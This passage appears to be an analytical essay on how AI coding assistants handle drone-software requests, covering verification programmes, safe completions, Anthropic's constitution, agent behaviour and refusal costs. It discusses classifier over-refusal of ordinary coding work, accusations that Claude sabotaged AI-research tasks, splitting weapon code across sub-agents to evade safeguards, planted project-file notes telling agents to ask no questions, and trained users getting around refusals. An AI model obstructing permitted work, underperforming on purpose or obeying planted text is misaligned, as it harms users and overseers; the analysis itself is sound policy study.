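| Description of the security work | The functions, the load and where the drone will fly |
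| Permission from whoever controls the system | Consent from people the drone will follow, or legal authority to stop other drones |
| Certificates, research and test reports | Aviation approvals, flight test reports and published code |
| Strong account security | The same |

Permission is the hardest of these to apply to drones. A power company can authorise an attack on its own computers, and the test ends when the contract does, but code that steers a drone into another drone may work just as well outside the test range. The programme could reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by approving only named projects and recording the help it gave.

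A pilot certificate is also weak evidence of a person's intentions, since it shows only that they passed a test and know the flying rules. Evidence tied to a specific job is more useful. For example, a fire service that drops ignition capsules for controlled burns could show its approved burn plan and the equipment manual.

Such a programme should cover only the few functions that an assistant would otherwise refuse. Most farmers and film-makers don't need those functions. Companies that build drones to intercept other drones would gain the most, but Anthropic would first have to make an exception to its weapons ban.

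### Privacy and people without an institution

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Drone projects can be especially revealing because they may contain the builder's home address, flight records and pictures of neighbours who did not consent. Linking a user's conversations over months reveals even more. In the cyber programme, people may also review what the automatic systems flag, so a false alarm can expose private work to a stranger.

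Companies could limit the intrusion. A system like Magnet needs only a list of components from each conversation, so in principle a company could keep the list and delete the text. It could also monitor accounts only for functions that mainly serve weapons. But deleting the text removes the explanation of the project, which leaves a wrongly accused user with little evidence for an appeal.

Verification also reduces privacy. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's cyber programme to the identity checks banks must run on customers, and notes that the programme rules out offensive security research from an anonymous account. Some organisations can use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data if they already have an exemption for certain models, but a hobbyist is unlikely to be able to negotiate one.

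The other main objection is that these programmes favour people backed by an institution. A university laboratory can provide a registration number and a letter from its director, but a retired engineer working at home may have neither. Anthropic limits individuals to the lowest cyber level, however skilled they are. A similar rule would suit hobby drones poorly, because volunteers write much of the shared software.

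Still, the cyber programme accepts independent researchers and maintainers of open-source projects at that level, so a programme can assess people who have no employer. A drone programme could consider years of public code, membership of a flying club or a reference from a rescue team. These take time to fake, but requiring them would also exclude honest beginners.

How much the exclusion matters depends on which kinds of help the company requires proof for. A hobbyist who can't get help with ramming other drones loses very little. But if the company also required proof for help with detecting people or dropping loads, a volunteer rescue group with no official registration could be refused help with the software it needs to find someone.

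## Ways to respond between full help and refusal

After weighing the function and the context, an assistant can help fully, refuse, add safety limits to the code, ask what the program is for, or write part of it and say what is missing. It could give any of these five responses to the stranger who wants a drone to search an area, find "a moving target" and follow it.

### Five answers to one request

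With full help, the stranger receives a working program that flies a search pattern, runs a detector and follows whatever the user has selected. A misuser would receive the same program but save little more than time, because follow code is free. Full help is a mistake for functions that are hard to get elsewhere, such as guidance onto a moving vehicle. Full help also works better without a lecture. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, lists needless warnings, moralising and unfounded suspicion among the habits to avoid.

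The assistant can also write the requested program with a minimum distance from the subject, a way to abort and a boundary the drone may not cross. Most honest users would want these safety limits, and a beginner might not think to ask for them. Someone who wants to misuse the program has to find and delete them. The limits don't stop a stalker, who can film someone from 8 metres away, and they get in the way when the job requires the drone to come close.

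Asking about the purpose is most useful when the answer changes the code. For example, the assistant could ask whether whatever the drone follows will carry a phone or a beacon. A film-maker would probably say yes and get a simple program that follows the phone's position, while a rancher would say no and get a cattle detector. A misuser could lie, but pretending to own cattle would only get them the cattle detector. Asking whether the purpose is lawful would achieve much less, since everybody would say yes and get the same code.

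Asking questions also has drawbacks. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they count unnecessary questions during simple agent tasks as a fault. If nobody is there to reply, as when a coding agent works overnight, the agent can build the most cautious version that would still be useful and put the question in its report.

An assistant might help partially by writing a program that makes a drone follow a subject the user marks on the screen, but leaving out the code that searches for a specific person from a photograph. The user gets a working program, but someone planning to misuse it also learns which part is missing and may get that part from another model. Partial help therefore does little to prevent misuse when the missing part is short or easy to find.

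The assistant has to be open about what it left out. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to keep its reasons to itself, but not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. With drones, hiding an omission can also be dangerous, because someone who doesn't know that the assistant has weakened the detector may rely on it near a road.

Finally, the assistant can decline and explain. The user gets a clear refusal, a short reason and perhaps another route, such as certified equipment or a licensed operator, but no code. A misuser learns roughly where the limit is, so the assistant should name the function it won't write but not the words that made it suspicious, because knowing those would help the misuser rephrase the request. Declining would be a poor answer to the stranger, who probably means no harm. When a refusal is right but the user is probably honest, Askell and colleagues suggest acknowledging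 the user's likely honesty.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained an earlier model, o3, to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it began training its models to give responses between full help and refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces the method with a question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a July 4 display or from someone building explosives.

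*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the research paper on the method, shows that rewording a request could change whether o3 answered it. Given two versions of the fireworks question that asked for the same information, o3 answered the more innocent-sounding one in full and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the technical figures even when the question sounded innocent. It explained why, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draw up a checklist for the supplier.

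The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the second, two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks for a program that releases a load over any person the drone detects. With invented scores, three possible answers would compare like this:

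the full program = 1.0 × 0 = 0

a bare refusal = 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1

a version in which a person chooses the drop point = 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7

An unsafe answer receives no reward, however useful it is, and a safe answer that doesn't help the user receives almost none. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, so a refusal that offers good alternatives receives more reward than one that offers none.

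At the same time, OpenAI changed the test in its rule on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The user's intent still matters in one situation. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would give to others.

To isolate the method's effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. Ties make up the missing share in the last column.

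| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between the two test models is cleaner, and it showed a gain mostly in helpfulness. Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts found similar results, with better safety on dual-use prompts but slightly worse safety on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The researchers think those extra failures were probably less severe.

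GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. All these results are only indirect evidence about drones, because the prompts covered wrongdoing in general, erotic content, hate speech and private data.

Judging the output suits questions where more detail means more danger. It suits code less well, because a program has to be exact to run, while a general answer about chemistry can still teach a student something. A grader would also find nothing wrong with the loop that makes a weapon follow its target, since a camera drone can use the same loop. The method leaves some honest people worse off, such as a professional with a fireworks permit, who would have got the figures from o3.

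OpenAI's new threshold answers part of this objection. Ordinary code for making a drone follow something hardly lowers the barrier to harm, so under that threshold an assistant should give a rancher the complete program. An assistant can also leave out a whole function instead of making the details vague. For example, it can write a complete detector without connecting it to a release mechanism. In the professional's case, a model that relies less on the user's story gives people less reason to invent one. The objection still holds when someone splits the work of building a weapon across many requests, because each output may be harmless by itself.

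### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement of who might be asking. The model is meant to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them. Askell and colleagues write that some tasks would be fine to help with even if most people requesting them meant ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the others is large. Help with a drone's settings is a plausible example.

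Claude is also supposed to weigh how many people the harm could affect, whether they have consented and whether the information is freely available. It should also consider whether it would cause the harm directly or only help a person who later does. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class to a future burglar. Both locksmiths may be at fault, but the one who breaks in is more to blame.

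Under its constitution, Claude needn't act as if it were "the last line of defense" against misuse. Anthropic has its own safeguards, and operators, the businesses that build products on the model, may have theirs. Claude can therefore accept that it will sometimes help with something mildly harmful. Operators can also supply context or set limits. A company that sells rescue software could state in its standing instructions that its users are trained crews, which would make a request for a load release more believable. A spraying company could restrict the model to spraying.

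Each safeguard may have been designed on the assumption that the others will stop an attack. This is a bigger problem with flight code, because a company that bans the account a week later can't get the code back. Still, the code is only part of a weapon, and an assistant that treated every program for making a drone follow something as the last step before an attack would refuse thousands of harmless projects. That argument is convincing for follow code but much weaker for code that sets off a charge, because few honest users would lose anything if the assistant acted as though nothing else would stop the attack.

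Critics also object to the reliance on judgement. Askell and colleagues admit that judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate than fixed rules would. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter argues that a model caught doing something wrong could produce a complicated justification that some of Anthropic's staff would accept, whereas disobedience by a model trained simply to obey would be unmistakable. The commenter was worried about models deceiving people, but drone requests raise a similar difficulty. If Claude helps one user with a release mechanism and refuses another, an outsider can't easily tell whether it judged carefully or made a mistake.

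*Claude's AI Constitution Series* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) recommends that Anthropic base the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Because privacy is a recognised right, this would give Claude a firmer basis for refusing to help track people without their consent, but it would not help Claude work out whether the stranger's "moving target" is a person.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic argue that rigid rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. For example, a ban on releasing loads near people would stop a lifeguard from dropping a float to a swimmer. But they also say that clear rules make sense when errors are severe or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions apply to fuzing a charge, arming it and steering a drone into people, so fixed refusals would suit those functions, and the assistant could use judgement for the rest.

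The constitution doesn't make that division. Its absolute prohibitions, which no user or operator can lift, cover weapons capable of mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure, but they don't mention drones or conventional weapons. A refusal to arm an ordinary drone therefore depends on Claude's judgement and Anthropic's usage policy.

### Coding agents that find weapon code halfway through

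A coding agent may not discover a project's purpose until it has changed a dozen files. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. An agent should therefore read the project's notes, object classes and release code before editing anything, at least when the task combines tracking people with carrying a load.

If weapon code turns up anyway, the agent should stop work on the project, even if it is partway through the task, and tell the user what it found. Half-finished flight code can also be dangerous, because a drone may take off normally and then fail in the air. The safest course is usually for the agent to undo its own unfinished edits, so that the files are as they were before the task, and tell the user it has done so.

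Deleting the user's other files or secretly adding a fault would be wrong. The agent may have misunderstood the project, which could be a game or a museum simulation, and a sabotaged drone could fall on a bystander. The constitution likewise recommends raising concerns or declining to continue rather than taking drastic action on Claude's own initiative, partly because Claude often lacks the wider context and somebody may have planted the evidence. If the code has a plausible innocent explanation, the agent can ask about it before deciding whether to continue.

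Project files can also contain text aimed at the agent, such as a note saying that a safety board has approved the release code and that the agent should ask no questions. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions in documents as information, not as orders. The note may be true, but it has no authority over the agent, and an instruction to ask no questions is a reason to look more closely.

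### Sub-agents that see only a fragment

In large coding jobs, an orchestrator agent often divides the work among sub-agents. A sub-agent might receive only a request for a function that opens a gripper when a number rises above 0.8, with no indication that the number is a detector's confidence that it has found a person.

Under the constitution, a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user toward its sub-agents, and it receives their results as information. Only the orchestrator sees the whole program, so it has to judge the program's purpose before dividing the work. It should also pass on relevant context, such as "this releases a float after a lifeguard confirms". A sub-agent that finds something at odds with this description should report it instead of silently working around it.

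This fails when the orchestrator is somebody's own script or an open-weight model. Claude, as the sub-agent, may then receive only harmless fragments, and no agent with safeguards sees the complete plan. Claude can still treat each fragment as if 1,000 unknown users had sent it. It would help with a gripper function, which parcel drones need, and decline a fuze function even without context. Beyond that, only monitoring across the account's conversations could connect the fragments.

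### When the model commands the drone

A model that flies the drone is more like a locksmith who breaks in than one who teaches lockpicking, because its own commands move the aircraft. It should be more cautious than when it writes code for somebody to review. It also needs a plan for refusing during a flight. Askell and colleagues note that stopping an AI is rarely harmful, but a drone in the air is an exception. If the model stopped answering, the drone might hover until its battery ran out. Before the flight, the builder should program what the drone does when commands stop coming. A model that decides to end a task should first send the drone to a safe landing place.

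The model can't be the only protection against collisions either. During one nine-second step in Gorpynich's experiment, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour could have covered about 12 metres. The software that vetoed Claude's moves relied on pictures the camera had already taken, so it could have missed a person who stepped into the path after the last one. A drone that flies among people needs sensors and software that react in a fraction of a second, whichever model controls it.

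### Limits in the software and users who delete them

The three most common limits in drone code are a minimum distance from people, human confirmation before the drone acts, and a boundary on where it may fly. Each may look like a single line of code, but it takes more care to implement.

Suppose a drone films a runner from behind and both move at 5 metres per second. The runner stops dead. The software takes 0.3 seconds to notice, and the drone then loses 2.5 metres per second of speed every second:

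distance before braking = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 metres

braking distance = 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres

The drone needs 6.5 metres to stop. If it follows at 8 metres, it stops 1.5 metres from the runner. To stay at least 3 metres away, it must follow at 9.5 metres or fly more slowly. A program that only checks whether the drone is currently more than 3 metres away would start braking far too late.

A confirmation step must also default to a safe action, so the drone should keep its load if the radio link fails or the operator doesn't respond. The autopilot should enforce the boundary so that it still applies if the program on the companion computer crashes.

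Anyone who has the code can remove all three limits. The minimum distance may be a single number, and another AI model can find the line for a user who can't program. The assistant could hide the limits or scatter them through the program, but honest users would then struggle to repair their own drones. Users would also get software that behaves in ways they don't know about, which conflicts with the constitution's honesty requirement. Limits like these protect well against accidents but delay a determined misuser by only a few minutes.

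Some limits are harder to remove because the program depends on them. If a drone follows a phone's position, it has nothing to follow once the phone connection is deleted. Deleting the confirmation step from a drone that drops its load where an operator has marked leaves one that flies to a marked point, which any autopilot can already do. Someone who wanted either drone to track a person would have to write that code separately. When two designs would serve an honest user equally well, the assistant should choose the one that is less dangerous once the safety checks are deleted.

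### A deliberately bounded assistant

*Building a Safety-Bounded AI Flight Diagnostic Assistant in QGroundControl*, a post on the PX4 forum, describes an assistant designed from the start with strict limits. The assistant helps users of QGroundControl, a ground-station program, find faults. A beginner might ask why the drone won't arm or whether the radio link is losing data. The assistant reads the drone's status, settings, health checks and recent messages, then explains the likely cause and suggests safe next steps. Its developer writes that the AI "must not become an unrestricted executor in the flight-control chain".

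The assistant can't arm, launch or move the drone, or change its flight mode or settings. It also can't disable safety checks, edit missions or geofences, or run arbitrary commands. In one version, the AI model receives the drone's data and can only write an answer. In another, it can request diagnostic tools from a short list, and QGroundControl runs on the user's computer and checks every request there.

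Two kinds of request go to the drone. One asks for a single data message, and the other temporarily changes how often the drone sends certain data. The user must approve each request, and QGroundControl rejects it if the drone is armed, is flying or has lost contact. Ordinary software enforces these checks, so a user who persuaded the model to try to disable a safety check would still fail.

The project is experimental and unofficial. The developer has verified only the version without tools, and only in simulation. Some requests timed out, and people still have to check the AI's conclusions. It also sends the drone's status and recent messages to an outside company if the user chooses a remote AI service.

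Someone who misuses the design gets some help with repairs but nothing that flies the drone. But the source code is public, so a programmer could build a copy without the restrictions. The design therefore protects honest users from the model's mistakes more than it protects the public from hostile users. It also works only because the task is narrow. A coding agent needs to change files to be useful, so its limits have to come from which functions it chooses to write.

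### Five requests and recommended answers

If a fruit grower wants a drone to spray fungicide over an orchard, the assistant should help fully, with a route, a flow rate that adjusts to the drone's speed and a pump that shuts off outside the orchard. It can mention the need for permits in a sentence. It doesn't have to question the grower's motives, because the program adds almost nothing to what someone planning misuse can get from a free autopilot, and drifting fungicide is a far more likely danger than an attack. If the user instead wanted to spray something over places where people gather, the assistant should decline, and Claude's absolute ban on helping with mass-casualty chemical weapons might apply.

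If a rancher wants a drone to find and follow stray cattle, the assistant should write the whole program and build in limits that suit the job. The drone should react only to cattle, keep far enough away not to disturb the herd, stay within the search area and return before its battery runs low. Someone who planned to hunt people could more easily start from a program that already tracks them. If the rancher later wants to add people to the detector, the assistant should ask what the drone will do when it detects a person.

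Suppose a coach wants to film an athlete who has agreed to it. The assistant should help, build in a keep-away distance based on the drone's speed, and ask whether the athlete can carry a phone for the drone to follow. If the athlete can't, the operator can mark them on the screen before each run, and the drone can hover when it loses sight of them. The assistant cannot check the athlete's consent, but neither version searches a crowd for a face, so the program is less useful to a stalker. The assistant should tell the coach that it has left out a search by photograph, which the coach doesn't need because they know where the athlete is.

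Suppose a lifeguard wants a drone to drop a life jacket to a swimmer. The assistant should write the detection, flight and release code, but let the lifeguard, who can judge the wind and waves, choose the drop point on the live video. The jacket should land beside the swimmer because a falling load can hurt someone. If the radio link is unreliable offshore, the lifeguard can approve the point before the drone leaves, and the drone then either releases the jacket there or brings it back. If Claude controlled the release directly, Anthropic's requirements for physical actions would also apply, since they cover machinery that could drop a load on a person.

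In the last case, a user asks for a drone that locks on to people and automatically releases its load over them, and gives no purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to facilitate acts of violence, and Anthropic bans putting weapons on drones, but the user mentions neither violence nor a weapon. Some of the people who might send this request are probably working on rescue drones, parcel delivery or a game, but others may want to kill somebody.

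Honest users don't need a program that picks a person and releases the load without anyone's approval. A parcel can go to a spot the recipient has marked, a lifeguard can choose where a float should land, and players in a game can carry beacons and stand clear of the drop zone. An attacker has much more use for such a program. The assistant should therefore decline to connect people-tracking to an automatic release, say that this is the part it won't write, and ask what the drone is supposed to deliver.

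The assistant shouldn't write the tracking and release code separately while it waits for an answer, because joining them would take only a few lines. If the user describes a civil purpose, the assistant can build the version that fits that purpose. Someone who lies about a rescue project then gets a drone that drops things where an operator tells it to. If the user won't give a purpose or rejects every version that leaves the decision to a person, the assistant should decline the project and be more careful with related requests in the same conversation.

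This answer would disadvantage a research team working on fully automatic sea rescue, which might want to reach dozens of swimmers faster than one operator can mark them. The assistant could still help the team test its detector on recorded video and simulate the drops. The team would have to write the code for the automatic release without the assistant, or use a verification programme if an AI company offered one for drones.

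## What refusing costs and what it prevents

If an assistant won't help a research team automate sea rescue by drone, the team can write the code itself. Many other people who ask for drone software can't program, so a refusal may end their project. A refusal may also stop an attack. A sensible policy requires comparing the value of the lost projects with the harm prevented, even though nobody has measured either well.

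### Who loses when an assistant refuses

Most drone owners would never notice a refusal, because existing products already do what they need. A grower can spray with the manufacturer's app, and a cyclist can buy a follow-me drone from a shop. Refusals harm people who need something that no product does, so counting all the drones in use would overstate the harm.

Farmers often need custom drone programs because herds, crops and terrain differ from farm to farm. If an assistant refuses to write a program to find stray cattle, the rancher with the broken fence has to look for them on foot, because hiring a programmer would rarely be worth the money for a few animals.

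Rescue teams rarely write software during a search, so a refusal usually delays their preparation by some weeks, though volunteers may give up on the tool altogether. A coding agent that refuses to repair a fault while somebody is in the water does much more harm, because that person could die.

Students and researchers usually need the software for a single project on a small budget. Few companies would sell a program that detects raised heads in a herd of wild animals. If an assistant refused to help with a project as large as Burke's ground station, a student team might spend hundreds more hours on it, though they would learn something from writing the code by hand.

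Refusals also put small firms at a competitive disadvantage. A company with its own drone engineers can work around a refusal in an afternoon, but a two-person surveying business may have to turn down the job.

### Complaints about false refusals in 2026

There seems to be no public count of how often assistants wrongly refuse drone work. The evidence from 2026 comes from other kinds of programming and mostly concerns filters against hacking.

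Many of the complaints are about Claude Opus 4.7, which came with a stricter classifier. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, says there were more than 30 reports about Claude Code in April 2026. Users said the classifier had blocked ordinary software development, work on the structure of biological molecules and teaching material on cybersecurity. It also failed to recognise some users whom Anthropic had already approved for security work.

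Some of the blocked tasks had nothing to do with security. On the forum of Cursor, one of the code editors Burke used, a user reported in *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations* that the filter stopped the model as it began to repair more than 160 files saved in the wrong text format. Another user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that the model blocked requests to change one setting from true to false, or even to write "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise in programming. Replying in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor blamed Anthropic's filters and said that many users were seeing false positives on legitimate code.

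*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) lists cases in which Claude Code blocked routine server checks, users securing their own programs, and work involving firmware, the software stored on a circuit board. The firmware cases are the closest to drone work. Drone builders install firmware whenever they put ArduPilot or PX4 on a new board, so they could plausibly run into the same filter.

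According to yurukusa, the filter reacts to everything in a session, so security terms pile up until even the word "continue" triggers a block and the user has to start a new session. This explanation is an outsider's guess, and yurukusa sells a monthly digest about such problems. If it is right, a weapons filter that worked the same way would cause trouble for drone builders, whose manuals are full of "arming", "targets" and "kill switches". A Cursor forum reply in *We are unable to complete this request* hints at this problem. It mentions a game developer who seemed to have been blocked for using words like "explode" or "destroy".

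We can't tell from these complaints how common false refusals are. By yurukusa's account, The Register found only two or three reports a month in mid-2025, but Claude Code may have gained many users since then. Most people who run into a block probably don't report it. Anthropic accepts that the problem is real. In June 2026 it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined new classifiers, though those were meant to restrict the development of advanced AI models.

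A rule can also cause false refusals even when the filter works as intended. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers complain that the tool blocks such copies even when a client has commissioned them. A rule against code that makes drones follow people would have the same fault, because it would block a coach who wanted to film an athlete with the athlete's consent.

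### Users who move to other tools

Cursor advised its blocked users to switch to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and a forum member in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy* recommended a provider with a different view of safety. Some users have automated the switch. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a tool that sends machine-learning research to rival models, built by Pietro Schirano, a developer who accuses Claude of sabotaging such work. Anthropic denied weakening Claude's answers as they are generated, but said it had limited some AI research skills when it trained Claude Fable 5.2.

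If honest drone builders move to an open-weight model on their own computers, they may lose the minimum distances and abort functions that a careful assistant would have added. The company that runs the assistant also can't monitor people who leave, so it can't detect misuse or stop it by banning an account.

A company can soften a refusal by passing the request to a weaker model. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement that requests flagged under Fable 5's restrictions on AI development would visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, as they already did for hacking and biology. Anthropic had initially hidden these restrictions. It argued that people can probe visible safeguards and that hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives, but it later called this the wrong trade-off. A hidden restriction on flight code would be as dangerous as any other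 omission the builder doesn't know about.

### Whether refusals make drones less safe

Refusals could make drones less safe if people then write poor code or copy something outdated. But AI advice can be dangerous too. In *ChatGPT for settings*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, one member says a client showed ChatGPT the logs of a few flights by a light, powerful quadcopter. The pilot had flown gently, so the logs showed little connection between the pilot's commands and the drone's rotation, which ChatGPT mistook for a fault.

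ChatGPT recommended cutting the drone's angular acceleration, which determines how quickly it can start or stop turning, from about 300,000 to 80,000 in ArduPilot's units. It also recommended more than doubling one gain, from about 0.05 to 0.12, and more than tripling another, from about 0.002 to 0.007. The forum member writes that these changes could have burned out the motors and made the drone so sluggish that it would very likely have damaged something around it. ChatGPT defended the advice very persuasively.

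Other members had better experiences. One, who wanted a plane to fly 82 kilometres, said AI had pointed out useful settings that were easy to miss. Another recommended using it for ideas and checking every change against flight logs.

This is one expert's story about an unnamed version of ChatGPT, and it concerns tuning an aircraft rather than writing a program that an agent can first run in a simulator. It is still a reason to value an assistant's help to beginners less, because they can't tell good advice from bad. A refusal may even prevent a crash if the user then asks an experienced builder, as the forum recommends, but it makes the flight more dangerous if the user asks a weaker model instead.

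### The ACLU's argument

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects more broadly to restrictions on drones. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, Stanley (2026) argues that American rules are turning drones into a tool for police, government and large companies, while ordinary people find them harder to buy and fly. At least 1,500 US police departments already have drone programmes by one count, and at least 6,000 by another.

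Stanley criticises broad new powers to seize drones and the Trump administration's December 2025 ban on foreign-made ones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI had reportedly held about 80 percent of the US market. Even before the ban, the American equivalent of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. Stanley also gives examples of what the public could lose. In one, an amateur photographer's drone in Texas revealed a river of pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse, which led to criminal charges.

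Stanley writes about law, but the argument also applies quite well to AI assistants. If an assistant refuses, a police force or delivery company can hire engineers, but a hobbyist or local newspaper usually can't. Only governments can negotiate different limits with Anthropic, which widens the gap. If ready-made drones become expensive, more people may build their own and need help with the code.

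The argument doesn't support helping with every request. Stanley accepts that drones pose real security threats, that people can use them to invade privacy, and that many places should ban civilian flights. Stanley mainly demands narrow powers, checks on their misuse and a fair process for the people they affect. For an AI company, that would mean refusing only a few functions and letting users contest a refusal.

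Stanley also writes that real threats from people flying with bad intent are "extremely rare" and that careless operators are behind almost all unauthorised flights. This is an advocate's judgement, based partly on conversations with security officials, but figures from New York are consistent with it. The city's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026). If even 1 in 23,000 were an attack, New York would suffer about one a month. But these figures count illegal flights, not requests for code, and people who want to add autonomy may have different motives from tourists who fly where they shouldn't.

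### Attacks with consumer drones

Even rare attacks can justify some refusals. The New York figure comes from a September 2026 report by the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, which reached a much more alarming conclusion than Stanley did. The forum warned that advances in AI and cheaper, deadlier drones posed a growing threat to American cities. Its director, Chuck Wexler, compared ignoring the danger to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

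The authorities say they stopped one such attack in June 2026. sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026) reports that the plotters meant to fly drones packed with explosives into buildings near the White House during a martial arts event, to make about 4,300 spectators flee. The plan allegedly also involved snipers. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Counterterrorism expert warns alleged drone plot reflects emerging '3D security' threat* (2026) reports that police arrested at least five people, including two men from Riverside County, California. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and the arrests don't prove that the drones would have worked.

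Armed groups in West Africa have carried out such attacks. On December 24, 2024, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a branch of Boko Haram, attacked a Nigerian army base with four drones carrying locally made grenades, injuring at least five soldiers, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*. In early 2025, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped home-made bombs from drones on military positions in Burkina Faso and Mali. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that one of these attacks, in Mali, killed a militia member and seriously injured about a dozen others. An ISWAP drone also killed two civilian herders in northern Cameroon in June 2025, according to Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*.

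ISWAP used armed drones only ten times between 2024 and 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, while a separatist group in Mali carried out 28 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025. Foucher, a counterterrorism expert, told the German broadcaster DW that ISWAP's armed drones were more a symbol than a "game-changer".

The groups seem to have learned mainly from other people. Foucher describes ISWAP's drones as part of a technology transfer from Islamic State. PRNigeria's *Military Uncovers Terrorists’ Weaponised Drone Tactics, Traces Possible Sponsors in North-East* cites unnamed sources who say that Nigerian troops found step-by-step manuals for modifying commercial drones, and signs of outside technical advisers. No public evidence so far establishes that AI-written code was used in these attacks or in the alleged plot near the White House. The clearest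 cases of AI-written weapon code are still the ones Anthropic reported, such as the rocket guidance software in Yemen.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Armed groups do use AI for other things. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions and published the results in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Trainers with links to Islamic State brought laptops and taught commanders to use the chatbots. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), one former commander describes dozens of members watching a demonstration on a big screen.

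Both factions set up AI units, which had five to 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access to the chatbots. They passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, which asked the chatbots and sent back the answers.

Some of those questions would look harmless to an assistant. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member recalls using AI to learn how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, which the fighters then did in an attack. Other members asked about explosives and how many fighters to send on a raid. Some members told Juelich that AI had helped them make better weaponized drones. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions advice on drone-delivered explosives. None of these accounts mentions a chatbot writing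 flight code.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities and does not claim that AI enabled attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. The evidence is what former fighters remember, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have changed their safeguards since then.

Even so, the study strongly supports refusing some requests. It shows that violent groups are organised enough to pay for subscriptions and train staff, and that they value quick answers to practical problems. The help also spreads beyond the person who asks, since one unit can serve a whole faction. Juelich thinks AI skills spread between groups by the same routes as drone skills, and a program that one member obtains could spread that way too.

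It is less clear how much the refusals achieved. Former members said the chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could get round the refusals, ask outside trainers for help or change accounts. That took effort, and an untrained person might have given up. ASIS International cites a more recent test in which AI models refused only 57 percent of prompts based on real terrorism cases. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that four leading chatbots had helped federal investigators posing as ordinary users to plan such attacks.

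In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich says strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if others don't care: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." That is a good reason for all companies to improve their safeguards. Until they do, each company's refusals prevent less harm than they could.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

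A simple inequality brings the two sides together. An assistant should refuse a type of request when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the request is hostile, and u is how much the assistant's help raises the chance that a hostile user causes the harm. H is that harm in dollars, and B is the benefit an honest user loses through a refusal. The left side is the average harm a refusal prevents, and the right side is its average cost to honest users.

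Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is hostile, a refusal costs an honest user $100, and the help raises a hostile user's chance of success by one percentage point, so u is 0.01. Refusing 100,000 such requests costs the 99,999 honest users about $10 million. It also lowers one hostile user's chance of success by one point. For the refusals to be worth it, one point of that harm must exceed $10 million:

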